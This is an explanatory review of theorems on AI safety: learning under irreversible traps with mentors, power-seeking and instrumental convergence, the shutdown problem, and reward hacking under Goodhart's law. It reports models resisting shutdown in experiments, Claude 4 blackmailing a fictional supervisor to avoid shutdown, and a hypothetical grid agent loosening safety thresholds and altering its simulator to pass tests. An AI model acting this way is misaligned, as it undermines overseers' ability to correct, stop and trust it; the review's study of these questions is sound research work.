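Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing, for a reward of 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that acting pays off in the most familiar situation and that similar situations have similar rewards. An algorithm that always acts on the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero. If situations are independent draws from one fixed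 distribution, a cautious algorithm can make its average regret approach zero by exploring outwards from what it knows. This guarantee depends on inaction being safe, so it would not cover a car in the fast lane, where doing nothing is dangerous.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) returned to very general environments. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent starts out believing that rewards could be as low as −L. With experience, it gradually comes to believe that familiar behavior won't lead to such low rewards, but that anything new might still bring −L forever. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. The agent also follows mentors at random times, less and less often, to learn from them.

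The safety theorem applies to any event that a K-bit program can recognize. If L is at least a constant times 2^K, the agent never causes such an event before a mentor has. The agent assigns a probability of at least roughly 2^(−K) to the hypothesis that the event will cause permanent disaster, and a large enough L makes that risk outweigh any possible gain.

A second theorem shows that the agent eventually does at least as well as its best mentor at almost all steps, but the L needed for safety makes this guarantee very weak. The bound on the agent's total shortfall over T steps, measured in squared differences, includes the term 6(L+1)²T^(2/3). The total can't exceed T, so the bound is vacuous until T exceeds 216(L+1)^6. For an event that takes 20 bits to specify, less than three characters of text, this is about 3 × 10^38 steps, even without the constant. The agent may do much better than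 the bound, but no computer can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent could build a successor without the same restraint.

### Traps and mentors in real deployments

The impossibility results apply to any environment that might contain a trap, but only observation can establish whether real deployments do. According to the software company Cosmic, a study by Anthropic found that 0.8% of AI agents' actions, or 8,000 in every million, appeared to be irreversible. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives messages to outside recipients as an example. Most of these actions are probably not traps in the theorems' sense, because a trap destroys much of the value that was still achievable. An embarrassing email rarely does that. A fatal error in surgery does, so some traps almost certainly exist. Observation is still needed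 to establish how often AI systems will encounter them and how severe they will be.

Real systems also start with more information than the learners in the impossibility proofs. No learner can be sure of doing well in both of Kosoy's environments, because nothing distinguishes action a from action b in advance. But human writing describes the dangers of cliffs and poisons, so a model trained on it can avoid them without trying them. Kosoy points out that people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do, so the difficulty is in transferring it to the algorithm. The theorems don't show that such a transfer must fail, or that it will cover a new kind of danger.

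The positive results depend on a reliable mentor, and no theorem guarantees that one will be available. The same Anthropic study found that 73% of agents' tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, but a person who approves actions is not necessarily a safe mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. To keep the total risk over a million steps to 1%, the mentor's risk of causing a catastrophe must be about 1 in 100 million per step. They suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

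Mentors may also have to take over in situations that another policy's actions created and that they would never have got into themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen regard how feasible it is for a mentor to stay safe in such situations as an open question. A surgeon with an excellent record might still fail when taking over an operation that a machine has half finished.

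## The power-seeking theorems

A trap deprives a learner of all the reward it could still have earned, and switching an agent off similarly prevents it from pursuing its goal, whatever that goal is. The idea of *instrumental convergence* is broader. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 formulation, some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims are usually said to include survival, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. Sceptics replied that machines need not share the instincts that make people want power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) tried to clarify the dispute with theorems.

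### Power as an average

Like the regret bounds, the power-seeking theorems assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. But here the agent already knows how its environment works and follows an optimal policy, so it does no learning. The theorems concern what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

A policy's *visit distribution* is how much time the agent will spend in each state, with a visit t steps from now counting as γ^t. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with a γ close to 1 cares about the distant future. If γ is 0.9, an agent that stays in one state forever has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, for that state and 0 for the rest. Multiplying each state's total by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value. The agent's options in a state are the visit distributions it can choose from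 there, and after a permanent shutdown it has only one.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average value the agent could achieve from s, over reward functions R drawn from some distribution:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where V*(s) is the value of the best policy for R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front turns a total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

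This measure of power depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every function in the distribution rewards only being switched off, the shutdown state has the most power.

### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues deal with this dependence by counting permutations. A permutation of a reward function assigns the same rewards to different states. In their usage, a comparison holds for most reward functions if, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many of its permutations support the comparison as support its reverse. They prove two main theorems, which hold for every discount rate:

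- If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. A copy is what results from swapping the labels of some pairs of states.
- If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, and the agent can't reach either region in any other way, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

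The proof pairs each permutation that favors the smaller set of options with one that favors the larger set, obtained by swapping the labels. No two permutations are paired with the same one, so at least half of the permutations that favor either set favor the larger one.

A corollary covers shutdown for agents that maximize their long-run average reward and can choose between several states in which to stay permanently. For any one of these states, such as being shut down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to end up somewhere else.

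For example, suppose an agent can settle in shutdown or in one of three other outcomes, and the four rewards are 0, 8, 9 and 10. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 permutations of the rewards. Shutdown is the best outcome only if it gets the 10, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the rest. Avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18 permutations. With 99 outcomes besides shutdown, avoiding it would be optimal in 99% of permutations.

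The 24 cases are the ways to assign four numbers to four outcomes, not agents or training runs. 18 out of 24 is a probability of 75% only if every assignment is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, which makes some assignments more likely than others. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

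Shutdown also has no special status in the count. A is likewise best in only 6 of the 24 cases, so avoiding A is best in the other 18. If A is a world in which the agent has seized every computer on Earth, avoiding that world is optimal under most reward functions. A defender could answer that seizing the computers would open up many further outcomes, while shutdown opens up none. That is plausible, but it is a linking assumption about the real environment, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

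### Randomness, reversible choices and detours

The majority against shutdown depends on how much control the agent has. Suppose that if the agent avoids shutdown, A, B and C are equally likely to follow. The agent should then compare the reward for shutdown with the average reward for A, B and C.

| Reward for shutdown | Permutations | Best choice if the agent can pick A, B or C | Best choice if chance picks |
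|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Avoid nothing: shut down | Shut down |
| 9 | 6 | Avoid shutdown | Shut down |
| 8 | 6 | Avoid shutdown | Shut down |
| 0 | 6 | Avoid shutdown | Avoid shutdown |

Now 18 of the 24 permutations favor shutdown. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because a one-in-three chance of each of three outcomes is not a copy of shutdown's single certain outcome. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to satisfy. They also leave partially observable environments to future work.

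Reversible choices matter much less than irreversible ones. If an agent can move between two states in one step each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The corollary concerns only where an agent settles, so a robot can pass through the middle of a room, or even pause there, without contradicting it. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave that state.

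Optimal agents also don't always head for the state with the most power. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (Turner, posting as TurnTrout, 2019) gives the example of someone choosing between college, which leads to two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third but still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3 under the random rewards above. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is optimal two-thirds of the time. The post corrected Turner's interpretation of an early version of the theorem, after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with it.

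The definition of power also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues point out that it seems wrong to conclude that a person has the power to win the lottery.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that turns an adjustable input, such as a reward function, into a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging any input that leads to the first set can make it lead to the second. If n rearrangements do this without producing the same input twice, at least n times as many inputs lead to the second set as to the first. In the example with four outcomes, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of A, B or C gives n = 3, which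 matches the count of 18 to 6.

This condition is easy to meet. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has five first moves, and a player who picks one at random avoids any given move 80% of the time. Such a player counts as retargetable and therefore "tends to seek power", although it doesn't choose moves to keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning algorithms will be more retargetable, because people want to direct them to many tasks. Even so, the theorem's result is a count over all the inputs a developer could have supplied, of which the developer supplies only one.

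### Agents shaped by training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) restricts the count to goals that training has not ruled out. A reward function is *training-compatible* if the agent's behavior in the training situations was optimal for it. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both training-compatible. The paper considers an agent that enters a new situation where one action shuts it down and where it can't reach any state it saw in training. Training did not constrain the rewards of these new states, so permuting those rewards in a training-compatible function gives another training-compatible function.

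In this model, the agent receives the shutdown reward once but can collect some other rewards repeatedly. If γ is 0.99 and the agent can move to another state and stay there, that state's reward counts 100 times. Shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is at least 100 times as large, and swapping the two rewards then makes the agent avoid shutdown. With n suitable states to swap with, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

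Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, which include a high discount rate and rewards that are never negative. The sign of the rewards matters because an agent that received −1 in every state would shut down at once to end its losses. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption of a random pick. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. These extra options hardly make the person less likely to walk away, because what they have learned about theft and cruelty carries over. Thorstad argues that leading AI models also learn features of situations that carry over to new ones.

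CoinRun supports part of this objection, because the wrong goal the agent learned was simple rather than arbitrary. Training therefore favors some compatible goals over others. This could make shutdown avoidance rarer or more common than n/(n + 1), and the theorem can't determine which.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for existential risk also requires that agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

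Thorstad calls one of his objections *premise shifting*. The theorems support the claim that an agent would resist being switched off, which helps answer people who say a dangerous system could simply be turned off. But the argument also needs a reason why the agent would try to disempower humanity. An agent that keeps its options open could use them for something harmless, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues try to supply that reason with a conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1. They label it a conjecture, so the objection applies mainly to people who cite it as part of the theorem.

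Another objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. With 12 dream states and three outcomes elsewhere, the best outcome is in Dreamland in 12/15, or 80%, of permutations. If defenders accept this conclusion, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, they can no longer treat all permutations alike, as they did in the argument about shutdown.

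The second reply is more believable, and it points to a weakness. The theorem remains true, but the size of the majority depends on how someone divides the world into states.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how an agent will act by permuting its values. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, however many permutations of its values would make it do otherwise. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him prefer robbing her, but his upbringing was never close to giving him those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of permutations that favor a crime without making him much more likely to commit one.

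This is a strong objection to turning a count into a probability, but it doesn't show that training will produce good values. Thorstad's evidence for good values includes a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act. Thorstad's own paper on shutdown describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down.

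Defenders have also offered reasons why training might favor power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a model with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behavior, so training would reinforce those goals. Carlsmith expects systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives to seek power by default, but takes seriously the possibility that this is not very hard to train away, because developers can deliberately train against it, which evolution never did. These arguments address how training selects goals, which the permutation count leaves out, but they are not theorems.

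### What follows if desires are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what would follow if an agent's desires were random. He found that rational agents would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping their desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, though such biases can be slight. The last finding partly agrees with Turner and colleagues. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

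Other philosophers question the informal reasoning that precedes the mathematics. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2025) points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

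*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the most careful defence, though only a partial one. It considers an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, without favouring any outcome over another. The agent chooses between positions, each of which gives it a set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. Survival usually fits this description, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcome as its death.

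This proof compares what is actually available and doesn't need to relabel states, so Dreamland is not a counterexample. An agent in Dreamland can't reach outcomes outside it, and an agent that chooses one of those outcomes may be unable to reach Dreamland. Neither set of lotteries includes the other, so the theorem makes no prediction.

But the theorem often makes no prediction about real choices either, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the others prefers the first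 position, where its expected utility is 1, compared with 0.92 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 0.25, compared with 0.11 in the first. Predicting the choice requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

The instrumental convergence thesis is more informative about agents that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could choose any lottery over outcomes that is available from any other position, so agents with almost any goal have reason to seek it unless they are already doing very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney expects the thesis to be much less informative in a world of many competing powers, where no agent can get close to absolute power.

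Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, or that one agent's power must come at another's expense. If each person in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the order without taking power from the others. Still, Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

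### The shutdown problem

Another formal argument about shutdown doesn't assume that the agent's goals are random. The *shutdown problem* is to design a competent agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about preferences and planning, an agent will try to prevent the button press if it prefers continuing to shutting down, and will try to cause it if it has the opposite preference.

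Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 4. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, it has a 50% chance of being shut down, which gives an expected value of 7. Blocking the button reduces the chance to 10% and gives 9.4, while pressing it raises the chance to 90% and gives 4.6, so the agent blocks the button. This assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button in itself. An agent that strongly disliked doing so could leave it alone.

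Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but also prefers dropping it when told to. A request is also evidence that continuing could be disastrous, which may lead the agent to prefer shutting down. This reply depends on the agent's values as well as its beliefs. An agent that doesn't care about harming people or about their wishes can learn from the request that continuing would harm them and still have no reason to stop. Thorstad accepts that defenders could assume such indifference, but argues that they would have to justify it, which Thornley's theorem doesn't do.

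Thorstad discusses an experiment on how real systems respond to shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, so unclear instructions may account for much of it. The results are limited evidence about more capable agents, because none of the tasks involved a catastrophe and the models date from 2025.

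Designing for the worst case can also make an agent less useful. One proposal trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In Thorstad's example, an agent can collect two coins instead of one by extending a game from two steps to five, but an agent trained this way does so only half the time. Adding coins to the longer game increases the loss without limit. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown when it matters, which none of these theorems measures.

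### How later papers cite the result

Citations of the power-seeking theorems can make them sound stronger than they are. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) says that theoretical arguments suggest self-preservation and power-seeking are "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization". It cites the 2021 version of Turner and colleagues' paper as one of eight sources, and adds that a sufficiently capable system will tend to acquire such subgoals whatever its final goal.

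The word "suggest" makes this a cautious claim, and the theorem isn't its only support. But the theorem's "most" guarantees only that, among the permutations that favor one side or the other, at least half favor keeping options open. In the example with four outcomes, a quarter of all permutations favor shutdown. The share that avoids shutdown gets close to 100% when the agent can choose freely among many other outcomes, but it is still a share of reward assignments. The agents in the theorem are also optimal from the start, so the theorem can't show that a system will acquire a subgoal as it becomes more capable. Turner and colleagues state that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

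*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, calls instrumental convergence a "central empirical-theoretical result", but the formulation it then quotes, from Bostrom (2012), is an informal thesis. The paper does discuss Gallow's objection, and it uses the convergence literature only as supporting evidence that such behavior is typical.

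## Theorems about optimizing the wrong objective

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions that a developer could have chosen, but a real developer chooses one, and it usually measures only something close to what they want. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version, known as *Goodhart's law*, is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it.

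These theorems concern an algorithm that optimizes a *proxy* for the *true reward*, which is what the developer wants. The mathematical question is when raising the proxy lowers the true reward, a failure usually called *reward hacking*. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling to collect bonuses and never finished the race. A theorem may show that a loss of true reward exists, that it is large, or that it is catastrophic, and papers on the subject do not always distinguish these claims.

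### Leaving out something of value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxy objectives that omit something people care about. In its model, the world has several attributes and people prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy rewards only some of these attributes. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum there, because otherwise the optimizer could trade some of it for more of a rewarded attribute.

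Suppose a video platform cares equally about advertising revenue a and the well-being of its community b, so the true value is a + b. The proxy is revenue alone. Let the highest possible well-being at each level of revenue be 10 − a²/10, so each extra unit of revenue lowers the highest possible well-being by more than the last.

| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
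| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The true value rises until revenue reaches 5 and then falls. The size of the fall depends on how low well-being can go. If well-being can't go below 0, the optimizer stops at a revenue of 10, and the platform is no worse off than at the start. If the minimum is −80, the true value ends at −50.

The main theorem generalizes this. Optimizing the proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every proxy that omits something if and only if the feasible states above any given utility form a *compact* set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, and without them it can fail. If each unit of revenue always reduced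 well-being by half a unit, the true value would be 10 + a/2 and would rise forever.

The theorem therefore establishes unlimited loss only for an optimizer that never stops and an attribute that can become bad enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can avoid the loss by updating the proxy. In the example, people would stop rewarding revenue once it reached 5. This guarantee assumes that the optimizer sacrifices well-being only when it gains revenue in return. If it might destroy well-being for almost no revenue, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.

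### Reward functions that never disagree

A developer might hope to find a proxy that is safe however hard the algorithm optimizes it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on one function never lowers the score on the other.

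In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This pair is unhackable if each policy is a fixed list of rooms, but not if the robot can also act at random. A policy of cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has an expected reward of 0.5 under both functions. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

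Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the value under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two non-trivial reward functions rank policies differently, some small shift in those frequencies raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and stochastic policies make every small shift available. The result still holds when only policies that nearly maximize the proxy are considered. For a finite list of policies that don't all behave identically,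 however, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is non-trivial and ranks the policies differently.

The theorem proves only that a loss exists. The loss could be a millionth of a point, and training might never produce either of the two policies. A dishwashing reward counts as hackable partly because it would give a low score to an agent that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, and that low score is no reason to worry. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of an unhackable proxy too restrictive and argues that a good definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true reward.

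### How far to push a proxy

Since almost every proxy is hackable, it matters how far an algorithm can safely optimize one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) answers this with geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction, and moving in that direction increases the reward. Training starts with a policy inside the solid and moves it in the proxy's direction. This also increases the true reward as long as the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

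In experiments on small simulated environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This figure includes drops of any size and depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards.

They also proved that a developer can avoid the drop by stopping early, given an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum, which is half the maximum if θ is 30 degrees. The rule prevented a drop in every experiment but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee doesn't hold if the true angle is larger than θ, and estimating θ requires some independent knowledge of the true reward, such as expert judgements.

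### Rare, extreme errors

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a reward model learns to predict human ratings, and a language model then trains to get high scores from it. Developers also limit optimization here, by penalizing *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from those of the base model it started from. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

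The proxy equals true utility plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose this probability is 1/t³ for the base model's answers, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A new policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises the average score by more than 1, at a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.013. A policy that gives answers with errors above a million one time in a million achieves the same gain at a KL divergence of about 0.00003. A penalty on KL divergence therefore can't prevent the model from getting a high score through rare, vastly overrated answers. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 1, and moving to rarer, larger errors would not reduce it.

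In the heavy-tailed case, the average true utility hardly changes, because nearly all answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic", but they mean only that the model is no better than the base model. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce a different policy.

They also proved that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true utility grow without limit. Their tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

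But independence probably fails in practice. Gao and colleagues had found in earlier experiments that true performance eventually falls as optimization continues, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because errors depend on utility. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, but occur only in mediocre answers. Selecting for very high scores then selects mediocre answers.

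### Catastrophe and the information in a proxy

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

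Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the developer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the developer's preferences. A superintelligent robot might then rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They have in mind settings where the second baseline is close to zero and the first is much higher. They call performance catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a threshold v between the two.

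Let q be the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Let p be the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this is highest. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · [ v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. The part in brackets grows with the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because the environment may not allow that outcome, so the proxy also has to identify many alternatives.

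With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the part in brackets is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. The real requirement could be much higher, but this minimum is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by considering a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the part in brackets to reach one terabyte with v = 0.5, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. It may be that small if nearly all possible records are meaningless noise, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is.

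The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same reward. Rewards are independent between groups, and p becomes the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same environments. This argument is less convincing for broad groups. If one group were "the power stays on and nobody has changed the safety settings", a capable agent might be able to reach it in half of all environments, and the bound in the example would then be less than 5 bits. The result therefore depends heavily on how well preferences generalize, which Marklund and colleagues leave mostly to future work.

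Their example of a catastrophe is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The utility company could fix this loophole after discovering it, but there may be too many others to list in advance. The scenario illustrates the theorem, which does not give the probability of such a failure.

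Limiting capability can help. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy combined with some limit on optimization does better than the first baseline. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their actual value. The theorem doesn't identify the right limit, and the improvement may be tiny. The abstract's claim that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes" is stronger than the theorem.

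The paper comes closer than the others to a theorem about catastrophe from AI, but it covers agents that maximize a fixed proxy with full knowledge of their environment. Companies usually freeze a model's parameters before deploying it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe, since the models may not pursue the proxy at all. They also leave open whether regularly updating the objective would avert catastrophe.

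### From three error terms to loss of control

Maier and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that without a principled limit on optimization, general-purpose AI is liable to end in irreversible loss of control. They start from the three error terms, for the hypothesis class, the data and the search. In practice all three are above zero, so the trained model is not exactly optimal. But this doesn't show how far from optimal the model is. For example, a classifier that is wrong in 2.1% of cases is not exactly optimal if the best possible one is wrong in 2%.

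To derive serious harm, Maier and colleagues add the premise that the objective differs from what the developer intended, and they apply theorems about the tails of the discrepancy's distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that this tail determines whether over-optimizing a proxy is useless (*weak* Goodhart) or harmful (*strong* Goodhart). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) removes their assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. In the *benign* case, where the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, optimization remains useful.

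Maier and colleagues accept that nobody can know which case applies, because nobody can write down the true goal. They still consider strong Goodhart the plausible default, since a proxy for human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained. This concern is reasonable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives it some support. But the three error terms don't imply that strong Goodhart is the default, and not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no evidence that it is heavy. The tests by Kwa and colleagues are weak evidence against heavy tails. In the most extreme case, the true value falls without limit, which can happen only if the true goal has no lower limit.

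They also argue that developers can't tell in advance where optimization becomes harmful. Karwowski and colleagues' rule finds a safe stopping point, but it needs an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which may be impossible to establish for a general-purpose system. Not knowing where the harm begins also makes it hard to choose the limit on optimization that Maier and colleagues want, because any particular limit could be too late or far too early. Limiting optimization may still be a sensible precaution against an irreversible loss, but the case for it then depends on a judgement about risk and, for loss of control, on instrumental convergence.

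### What measurements add about size

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured reward hacking in language models by testing how often they exploited loopholes in tool-use tasks. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models also succeeded at 86% and 89% of the tasks, so a lack of ability does not explain why they didn't hack.

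DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero trained without its reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats this comparison as suggestive evidence that such training encourages exploits, though the evidence comes from only one family of models. It also advises against pooling rates from different tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports that advice. Across 21 text-based games with four types of hack, a model's behavior in one setting did not predict its behavior in another.

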